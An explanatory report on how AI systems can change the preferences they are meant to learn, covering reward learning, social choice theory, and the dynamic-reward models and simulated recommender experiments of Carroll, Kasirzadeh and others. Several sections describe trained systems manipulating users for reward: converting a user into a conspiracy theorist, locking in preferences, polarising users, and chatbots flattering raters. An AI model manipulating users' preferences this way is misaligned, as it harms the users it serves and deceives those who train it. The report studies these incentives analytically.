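# Preference change caused by AI as a shared flaw in individual and collective alignment models

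## How alignment models take people's preferences as given

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems follow somebody's values, whether those of a user, an institution or humanity at large. Nobody can write out in full what people want from an open-ended system such as a chatbot, so developers mostly have the system learn it. People compare outputs, rate them or vote on them, and the developers fit a mathematical model to their answers. Researchers use tools from statistics and machine learning to model a single user, and they add social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that deals with voting, to model many users at once.

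Individual and collective alignment models both start from preferences, meaning a person's ranking or valuation of outcomes, and normally assume that these exist before the AI acts and that the AI does not alter them. This report calls this the fixed-preference assumption. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) finds it in most approaches to alignment and argues that it conflicts with decades of evidence from psychology and economics. One of the paper's examples is YouTube, whose recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. If the paper is right, a system that learns what its users want also helps determine what they will want next.

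### One person, a group, a population

A principal is a person whose wishes an AI system is supposed to serve, and models differ in how many principals they assume. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, in that order. (They write "stakeholder" where this text has "principal".) Single/single delegation involves one human and one system, multi/single involves several humans who share one system, single/multi involves one human and several systems, and multi/multi involves several of each. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough for a system to model it as one, though they consider it an open research question when that is the case.

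They also argue that a method built for one principal seldom keeps serving only one. Outsiders want a share in any system powerful enough to affect them. Its builders may disagree over how to use it, and they have a strong incentive to sell copies.

In this scheme, "multi" covers both a committee of five and the users of a chatbot with a billion accounts. For preference change, it helps to separate these cases and distinguish between one person, a group and a population as principals. Groups and populations differ more in how they are modelled than in size. A group model includes each member's preferences separately, while a population model uses the shares developers find by questioning a sample, without representing any particular person.

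### The same input in three forms

With one principal, the usual method is reward learning. A reward function r gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and reward learning infers those numbers from the person's choices, ratings or comparisons. Comparisons are the common case. A person sees two outcomes, y and y′, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the pick to the hidden numbers:

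P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If y's reward is one point higher, the person picks y about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change it. To fit the model, a program searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

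*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to people who decide which of two hypothetical patients, A or B, should receive a kidney. Each patient has features F, such as the number of dependent children or the years spent on the waiting list, and each participant has a weight β for every feature. The logarithm of the odds that the participant chooses A is the sum, over all features, of β times the difference between A's value and B's value. Suppose a participant's weight on dependent children is 0.5 and A has two more children than B, with everything else equal. The log-odds are then 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the model predicts that the participant will choose A about 73% of the time. The weights do not vary over time, so the model treats a comparison made on Monday and one made the following week as measurements of the same preferences.

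Developers of language models rarely fit a separate function for each user. Instead, they pool the answers of many annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains how this changes the formula. For a given prompt, P(y preferred to y′) now stands for the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′, while the right-hand side of the equation stays the same. If 70% of annotators firmly prefer y and 30% firmly prefer y′, the fitted rewards differ by about 0.85, the same gap as for one indecisive person who picks y 70% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who work this way treat conflicting answers as noisy observations of a common truth, although the fitting amounts to a kind of election (under ideal conditions, it ranks responses as a voting rule called the Borda count would).

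Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on the pooled reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift much of the model's output towards the higher-scoring response. The training objective does not represent how this output affects the people who read it, so a response's reward stays the same no matter how many people have read it.

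A group needs a different sort of model, because each member's ranking counts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) defines a preference profile as a list of rankings, one per person, over a shared set of alternatives. Each ranking may include ties but must compare every pair of alternatives and contain no cycles. A rule that combines the profile into a full collective ranking is called a social welfare function, and one that selects a winner is called a social choice function.

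The entry's opening example has three voters and three alternatives. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle in which no alternative wins.

Suppose someone persuades voter 3 to swap C and A. The ranking becomes A, C, B, and A now beats both rivals. A swap by voter 1 would instead elect B, and a swap by voter 2 would elect C. Someone who can swap the top two choices of whichever voter they choose can therefore produce any winner without changing the rule. Standard aggregation theory deals at length with how the rule should treat the three rankings, but not with how voter 3 came to hold theirs.

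### Arrow's assumption

Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, explicitly took people's preferences as given. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he asked whether a procedure can lead from "a set of known individual tastes" to social decisions while meeting a few natural conditions. In their now usual form, these conditions require a rule to produce a ranking from any profile of individual preferences, follow unanimous preferences, give no single person the power of a dictator, and rank any two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more alternatives. In his proof, individual tastes are inputs that the procedure does not change.

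The article was part of a longer study, the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which states the assumption explicitly. As quoted on Quotewise, a quotation site that gives no page reference, Arrow writes that "individual values are taken as data" and that the decision process cannot alter them. Arrow calls this the standard view in economic theory and part of the classical liberal creed, and adds that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all objected that it was unreal. More important here, Arrow says that if the method of social choice can affect people's values, it becomes much more difficult to learn what it means for one method to be preferable to another.

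A town can decide what to do with an empty plot by one of two procedures. One leaves most residents wanting a park, while the other leaves most of them wanting a car park, and in each case they get what they then want. Judged by the resulting preferences, both procedures do perfectly. Ranking them requires a further standard, such as what the residents wanted at the outset or what they would want after longer thought, and the profile of resulting preferences contains neither.

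When tastes change for outside reasons, it seems enough to run a rule built to handle every possible profile of preferences again. But if the rule's own verdict changed the voters' preferences, running it again only brings back the question of which vote should count. The economist Ian Little's 1952 reply to Arrow fits the first case. He argued that when tastes change there is "a new world and a new order", and that nobody need demand that the new order resemble the old. The second case is different because the many profiles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them, are preferences that the same people could have had in other possible worlds. They don't represent stages that the rule's verdicts lead people through.

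The same problem arises when an assistant serves a single user. If the assistant changes the user's reward function, it can score well by the new function and badly by the old one, or the reverse, and reward learning does not determine which function to use.

Different people have built alignment models for one principal, for several and for very many, using different mathematics. The models sometimes reach the same conclusion, such as that a system will serve people better the more feedback it gets from them. Scientists often treat such agreement as a reason for confidence, a practice that philosophers of science study as robustness analysis. But that confidence depends on the models differing in the assumptions that might be false. If models for one person, a group and a population all share one false assumption, their agreement may be little reason for confidence.

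### Preferences, beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

Experiments can test how false the assumption is in practice, but they are easy to misread because experimenters observe only behaviour, such as a click, a vote or a tick in a box, and never see preferences directly. Critch and Krueger write the relation as B(p) = b, where p is a person's preferences, b is the behaviour an observer records, and B is everything in between, including beliefs, attention, memory and planning. Inferring preferences means solving the equation for p, so a mistake about B leads to a mistake about p.

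Beliefs are the part of B that causes most of the problems here. In their example, a doctor, Alice, prescribes penicillin to a patient who is severely allergic to it. An observer who assumes that Alice knows the facts has to conclude that either she wants to harm the patient or the allergy has gone. Her intern, Bob, sensibly concludes that she hasn't heard about the allergy. If Bob mentions it and Alice changes the prescription, her behaviour and one of her beliefs have changed, but she still wants the same thing for the patient.

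An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, such as a policy, a party or a group of people, and it combines preferences with beliefs. A voter may oppose a carbon tax because they believe it will raise heating bills. A chatbot that convinces the voter that it won't can turn opposition into support without changing how much they value a warm house relative to a stable climate. Most experiments on whether chatbots, writing assistants and social media feeds change people's minds measure attitudes by asking participants, before and after, how far they agree with a statement or how warmly they feel about a party. A change in these ratings usually doesn't show whether participants' preferences changed or only their beliefs.

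A person's approval rating can shift because AI changed what they want or because it changed what they believe. The difference may not matter much for a developer who trains a system on approval ratings, since the shifted rating enters the reward function either way. It matters a good deal for the larger claim that AI changes what people want, because a person who has learned a true fact from a chatbot has no obvious reason to complain.

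### How much preferences move without an AI

People's preferences also change without AI, which is called natural preference change. Kanwal and Tran review research finding that older people give more weight to close relationships than adolescents do, that people become less patient when hungry, and that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure at first. Induced preference change is the part that would not have happened without the AI system, so measuring it requires knowing or estimating what the same people would have wanted otherwise.

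The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives an idea of how large that baseline can be. They invited participants to five online sessions, up to three days apart, and nobody tried to persuade the participants between sessions, by AI or otherwise. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, some medical (life years gained from the transplant, chance of rejection) and some not (past violent crimes, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis). Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that participants would not recognise them. In two easy pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis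 covers the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs. These rates are compatible with rewards that never change, so they can't be read as the rate at which moral preferences change. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person with fixed rewards gives the unusual answer anywhere from almost never to half the time, depending on how far apart the two rewards are. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it rises with the difficulty of the pair, the number of features a person uses and the time taken to answer. The link with difficulty, at least, is weak support, because fixed rewards also give the most variable answers when the two rewards are close.

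Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence that preferences really changed. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often a participant's models from two sessions agreed on new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew. The correlation was small (−0.12), but noise alone should not make agreement depend on the time between sessions.

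The drift also varied between participants. The researchers split the sample at the median on both measures and found 147 participants who were stable in their answers and in their fitted models, and 153 who were unstable in both. Personal prediction models based on Bradley-Terry had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable participants than for the stable ones. For the unstable participants, a model trained on one session also became less accurate as more questions passed, clearly so in three of the four sessions tested. Some of this is a result of the grouping, because the researchers selected these participants for their inconsistency between sessions. A language model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers predicted individuals less well than the personal models did in every category, including the stable ones.

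The cause of the drift is less clear. Many of the people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. This could be fatigue, which a designer should probably ignore. It could also be that people were working out what they really think, in which case the designer should trust the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell the two apart from records of choices alone, and will also have to ask people for their reasons. They also note that their participants were laypeople judging invented cases, and that the study lasted about two weeks at most. The natural change over months or years could be much larger.

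Using these numbers as a baseline is also complicated by evidence, collected by Kanwal and Tran, that people often form a preference when asked for it, so the question partly shapes the answer. Making three hundred decisions about kidneys in two weeks also gives people an unusual amount of practice in thinking about the subject. If an experiment compares people only with their earlier selves, its estimate of the AI's effect will therefore include ordinary wavering, natural drift and the effect of being questioned. Researchers can remove all three by adding a control group that answers the same questions on the same days without the AI.

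## One user in theory: an assistant that can change its user's mind

Researchers can also use a mathematical model to study whether an AI system scores better when it changes what its user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues built such a model for a single user and applied it to the ways developers train recommender systems and chatbots.

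In one example, a user asks an assistant to help them eat healthily and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, the user tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise the user's future satisfaction, and that in training, soothing people's worries about their health earned more reward than constantly encouraging them to eat well. The assistant will ignore the original request and support the bad diet. The user will end up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified them at the start.

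### From one reward function to several

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An MDP has four parts. The states are the situations the system can face, and the actions are the things it can do. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next if the system takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for each such step. A policy, written π, is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps:

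R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms)

The horizon, H, is the number of steps. The same R scores every step, so a developer who uses it to represent a user's wishes makes the fixed-preference assumption.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) drops the assumption by adding a set of possible mental states for the user. Each mental state θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ). The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the user's mental state as well as the world.

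θ covers everything about the user that affects their ratings, including beliefs and moods, so a change in θ need not be a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that somebody who has only learned a new fact should not normally count as having a new reward function. But they think that reward learning can't reliably separate preferences from the rest, and they model the reward functions that it would produce in practice.

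Their main example has a user, Bob, and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he is back in his natural state by the next step. Bob's ratings depend on his mental state:

| Bob's mental state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
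| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, Bob's natural reward function gives a total of 30 to a system that always does nothing and −300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. His reward function as a conspiracy theorist gives the first system −300 and the second 300. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if, as here, no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have. The designer therefore has to decide which of Bob's ratings count.

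Bob holds his other ratings only because the system influenced him, but that isn't enough to show that his natural ratings are the ones that should count. The paper illustrates this with a second example that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two the same way.

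The problem may arise partly because the model gives a person only one reward function at a time. Kanwal and Tran review research suggesting that people hold short-term wants, longer-term commitments and abstract values at once, and that these can conflict. Diana on the couch may want to be left alone and also want to be someone who exercises, but a DR-MDP has to represent both wants with a single number.

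### Scoring each step by the user's current ratings

A designer settles the ambiguity by choosing an objective, which is a rule for scoring a whole run of steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four resemble current practice, and most of the others are meant to limit influence or to build in a judgement about which ratings are right.

The real-time reward objective scores each step by the mental state the user is in at that step, θₜ:

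Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, while doing nothing gives 10 at every step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

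A defender of real-time reward can accept this result, arguing that Bob gains more than he loses if the numbers are right, and that his natural self would have rated the conversion lower than −100 if it were so bad for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would require Bob to exaggerate strategically. Over 100 steps, he could protect himself only by rating the first conspiracy video below −8,900. His converted self could then raise his own ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

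The problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary MDP, but only after someone has decided which ratings count. Another objection is that no new kind of model is needed, because a state in an MDP can include anything. The designer could add Bob's mental state to it and use one fixed reward function that returns −100 or 100 depending on that mental state. Carroll and colleagues answer that if each step's reward depends on Bob's mental state at that step, this is the real-time objective again, with the same result. If it doesn't, the designer still has to say which mental state should score which step. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once a designer has chosen any objective for a DR-MDP, some ordinary MDP has the same best policies. The proof puts the whole history into the state and gives the whole score at the end.

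In another of their examples, a user in the original mental state rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, the user rates doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Doing nothing is five points ahead under both reward functions, so the example isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective, which adds up ratings made in different states, therefore favours influence that the user would reject in either state.

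That could only be right if the influenced user's 25 stands for something better than the original user's 5. Reward learning from comparisons can't establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' rewards, and that difference is five points in both mental states. A researcher who only asked the user to compare the options would find the same preferences in both states.

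### Scoring everything by the user's first ratings

The initial reward objective uses the user's starting mental state, θ₀, for every step:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

A developer gets something like this by learning a user's reward function once and then training a system to score well on it over long interactions. The appeal is that the system can't raise its score by making the user easier to please, since the user's later ratings don't count. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone.

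If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, however, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Even if he somehow returned to his natural state and hated them, the system would still show him more, because his old reward function gives 100 for doing so. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning the reward function periodically may not help, because a user who is already locked in may ask for more of the same.

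A system can also serve a user's initial preferences by changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then dislike the life. The initial reward objective favours encouraging him to become a poet and then to stay one for ever, even though he by then rates his life at −10 per step.

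The assistant may not have wronged Derek, who said from the start that he wanted poetry more than happiness. Carroll and colleagues claim only that his later unhappiness should count for something, and that the initial objective gives it no weight. They add that the loss has no limit, because replacing the −10 with any lower number leaves the best policy unchanged.

In a further example, which they call implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always falls one short of his target, so he drinks one and his reward is −1. The assistant can raise his target to three by frightening him about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His original reward function scores this at 0, an improvement, but his new one scores it at −5 because he is both missing his target and anxious.

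### Scoring after the fact, or one step at a time

The final reward objective scores the whole run by the user's mental state at the end, θ_H:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

For Bob, this is the worst choice so far, though it sounds reasonable because people often judge things better in hindsight. Even with a single step, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because the score ignores his original objection and uses the rating he gives after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

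Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for training chatbots on people's ratings. A rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so the rating reflects any effect the answer had on their views. Flattery, an air of authority or leaving out awkward facts can all raise the rating. The researchers suggest this may help explain why chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

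The myopic reward objective tries to prevent influence by ignoring the future. At each step, the system takes the action that the user, as they are now, rates highest:

maximise R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), one step at a time

A myopic system leaves Bob alone in his natural state, because converting him means an immediate loss of 100 and the system ignores later gains. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. According to Carroll and colleagues, most recommender systems at the time of their paper were myopic. RLHF is also myopic if a step is a chatbot's whole reply, but it resembles final reward if a step is a single token (a word or part of a word). *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, supports the myopic reading. It argues that raters still compare responses within a single session, which favours replies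 that feel supportive in the moment over those that would help in the long run.

The next table compares the scores for two policies over three steps. For the myopic objective, it gives only the first step's score, because that objective includes no later steps.

| Objective | Bob starts natural: always influence / never | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist: always influence / never |
|---|---|---|
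| Real-time | 100 / 30 | 300 / −80 |
| Initial | −300 / 30 | 300 / −300 |
| Final | 300 / 30 | 300 / 30 |
| Myopic | −100 / 10 | 100 / −100 |

The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist under two of the four objectives if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one under all four, although he would recover after one step without it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these objectives only loosely match real training methods. They assume, among other things, that the system's observations are enough to reveal the user's mental state, and that different people's mental states change in the same way. Without these assumptions, the learned reward function is a mixture across many people and moods. They argue that this mixture would probably still favour some unwanted influence, because nobody designed it to weigh those people and moods correctly,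 but this case is harder to analyse.

Chatbot developers often pay people to rate conversations they didn't take part in. Training then favours replies that influence the rater, which may or may not also influence the user who later reads them.

### What counts as an influence incentive

So far, "influence" has meant whatever the system does to Bob. The paper's formal definition compares each policy with π₀, a policy of always doing nothing. Under π₀, the user's mental states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on follow some probability distribution, which the paper calls the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the user if it produces a different distribution:

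P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the user. If even one of the best policies lets the user's preferences evolve naturally, the objective creates no such incentive.

By this definition, a system can influence someone without changing them. In one case, Bob is a conspiracy theorist throughout, so his reward function stays the same, but it would have changed if the system had done nothing. Lock-in is therefore a form of influence, and a researcher who only compared Bob before and after would miss it.

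The definition also applies regardless of intent, so it includes side effects, such as when a system is trained for an unrelated goal and its best policy happens to shift people's views. Some earlier research on incentives excludes side effects on the assumption that accidental influence tends to be less harmful. Carroll and colleagues include them because that assumption seems to fail in many real settings, and one of their sources found that it failed in a simulated recommender system.

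The weak point is π₀, because it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A recommender, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as doing nothing in their clickbait example, and admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

With this definition, they prove a general result about real-time reward. Theorem 1 covers any finite DR-MDP in which the user has two possible reward functions, outcomes involve no chance, and a particular influence action permanently switches the user from the first function to the second. Write θ_A for the original mental state and θ_B for the influenced one. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited run, of policy π starting from state s and mental state θ. The theorem says that real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

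r̄(π, s*, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting state, s* is the state that follows the influence action, π′ ranges over all policies that never influence the user, and ε is a positive number. In words, if the system can earn a higher average reward from the influenced user than it could ever earn without influencing them, the best policy over a long enough run is to influence them.

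The reason is that the loss from influencing the user occurs once, while the gain comes at every step. Bob's example doesn't quite fit because his conversion wears off, but it would if the change were permanent. Influence would then yield a long-run average of 100 per step, compared with 10 without it. Over H steps, the net gain from influence would be 90H − 200, which is negative for two steps and positive for three or more.

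The condition is easy to meet because it requires only a reachable mental state in which the user keeps giving higher ratings, whether or not the change is good for them. If the change were permanent, Diana's trainer would meet it just as Bob's recommender does. But the theorem describes the best possible policy, and training may never find it. Carroll and colleagues say it is still largely an open empirical question whether real recommender systems learn harmful long-term strategies.

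### How far ahead the system looks

Theorem 1 seems to be a reason to keep the horizon short. Researchers had previously disagreed about whether this helps. Some recommended myopic systems to avoid influence, others had examples of influence with a one-step horizon, and one had suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects.

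The training horizon affects what the system can learn to do. If changing a user's mind in a certain way takes ten steps, a system trained with a five-step horizon can't do it in training. A shorter horizon rules out such strategies, but also useful ones like teaching someone a difficult concept.

The horizon also affects whether influence increases total reward. The system could convert Bob in a single step, but under real-time reward this is only worthwhile if it has at least three steps to make up for the lost reward.

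The last effect favors a longer horizon, because a system with a short one can miss the damage its influence does later. The paper's example is clickbait, which earns more reward than news at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives a reward of 5 for a news story and 8 for clickbait, but after one piece of clickbait gives only 2 for anything. A myopic system picks the clickbait. A system that looks two steps ahead compares clickbait now (8 + 2 = 10) with news now and clickbait next (5 + 8 = 13), and shows the news. If it replans after each step, it makes the same choice every time and never shows the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

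A change that removes one kind of influence can introduce another. A recommender with a longer horizon may stop showing clickbait and start building addictive habits, which take many steps to form and bring reward later. A single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, falling by 1 at each later step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

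Developers may not know what horizon their system has. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video myopically, but by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. This prediction depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the whole session's watch time. They warn that real recommenders are more complicated, and that nobody has yet measured how much the complications weaken the effect.

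### How much toy examples can show

Critics can fairly call these examples toys, since Bob has two mental states, the system has two actions, and Carroll and colleagues made up the numbers. They defend the numbers as ones that people might plausibly give if asked. Someone who despises conspiracy theories may well say that they would never want to see any, even if they later came to believe them.

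The stronger defence of the examples is that they serve as counterexamples. Even one simple counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an objective never favours unwanted influence. The examples also assume that the designer knows all of the user's possible reward functions and how each action changes them. No real designer knows this much, but choosing whose ratings count is still difficult under this assumption, so the difficulty can't just be a result of missing data. However, counterexamples do not show how often the problem arises or how large it is, and the paper has no data from real users on either point.

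A more realistic case, added at a reviewer's suggestion, is based on Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to study cooperation between people and AI. The human player can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do more. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. Under real-time reward, a robot partner has an incentive to block the plates until the player switches to onions and learns to like them. Under initial reward, if the player starts out liking only deliveries, the robot has an incentive to keep them away from the onions in case they come to enjoy that task. This is still a thought experiment, since the incentives were worked out without training a robot.

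The model also leaves out other people, so Bob has no friends who could talk him out of his new beliefs or adopt them. Carroll and colleagues think one could easily extend the model to a society by letting θ stand for its combined preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) instead treats the DR-MDP as an analysis of a single user, and studies how a society's structure and the differences between its members affect the outcome.

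There is some experimental evidence that training can find the policies the theory predicts. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a safety-trained chat model that was trained further to earn users' thumbs-up and then very occasionally manipulated them.

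## One user in training: a simulated recommender and chat assistants rewarded by feedback

To test whether training leads to the kind of policy Theorem 1 describes, researchers need to train a system on users and watch the users' preferences change. Real people's preferences are hidden, so two early experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used simulated users whose preferences changed by rules the researchers wrote.

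### A recommender with simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed in which each item and each user's taste is a point on a circle. The engagement a user gets from an item is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite side of the circle. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to

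(the item's share of the mix) × e^(β × engagement)

This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many. The parameter β measures how reliably users pick what they like, and here it depends on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If the mix is even, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per choice for a user at 80° and 0.86 for one at 270°. These differ only because the second user chooses more predictably. A recommender therefore gets more engagement from users at 270°, whether or not they are better off there.

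The users' tastes start at around 130°. Users expect future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one, and they drift towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. This rule is adapted from an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues (2021). A recommender can therefore move users by filling the feed with one kind of item. With a random feed, which the paper uses to estimate natural preference change, most users drift towards 80°.

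The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run, which amounts to maximising real-time reward. The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. The short-horizon one moved them in the same direction, but much less. The table shows how the items users chose score under their preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed.

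| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one. But the items users chose had roughly zero value when judged by their initial preferences, and negative value when judged by their natural preferences.

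The researchers trained the penalised version by rewarding the sum of all three columns, weighted equally. It kept users much closer to both their initial and their natural preferences, but engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty. The paper calls this reduction slight, though a company might disagree. The penalty also applies to good changes. If a recommender helps someone discover a love of opera that a random feed would never have produced, the penalty lowers its score just as it would for a harmful change.

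A company couldn't fill in this table directly, because it sees only what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict users' choices in 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of their next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers used the model to simulate the user's next choice, added it to the history, had the new recommender respond, and repeated the process.

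The model predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of change. It was less accurate for recommenders it had not been trained on. It estimated the long-horizon recommender's score by natural preferences as 2.05, but the true score was −1.09, although it still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. The method also needs the choice formula as an input (in Critch and Krueger's notation, it assumes B to solve for p). With real users, nobody knows that formula or can check the model's estimates.

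### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as changing users to get more engagement from them later. They call this strategy learnable if a recommender could gain by using it. A recommender exploits the strategy if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition avoids having to say what it means for a recommender to do nothing. However, it leaves out accidental influence, and the world it uses for comparison can only be simulated.

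Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research finding that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, and say they greatly simplified it.

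The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's politics. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. Suppose that eight right-wing posts bring the left-wing user to the 75% limit. Each one gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post would, or 2.4 fewer in total. Each of the 15 left-wing posts that follow then gets an extra 0.35, or about 5.3 in total. The recommender did the same with users it had not been trained on, but not with the centrist, who could not be polarised in the simulation.

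This is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, while industrial systems use neural networks without that guarantee. They also report that a cruder recommender, which chose the first ten posts at random and then showed only the most-clicked source, earned a similar reward. They infer that training produced tampering even though a safer policy was nearly as good, but the cruder recommender also polarises people, because about a third of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side.

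Both experiments show that training can find an influence strategy if one exists, but not that one exists for real users, because the researchers assumed preference dynamics under which such a strategy increases reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to influence users. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but the change they simulate is in the probability of a click.

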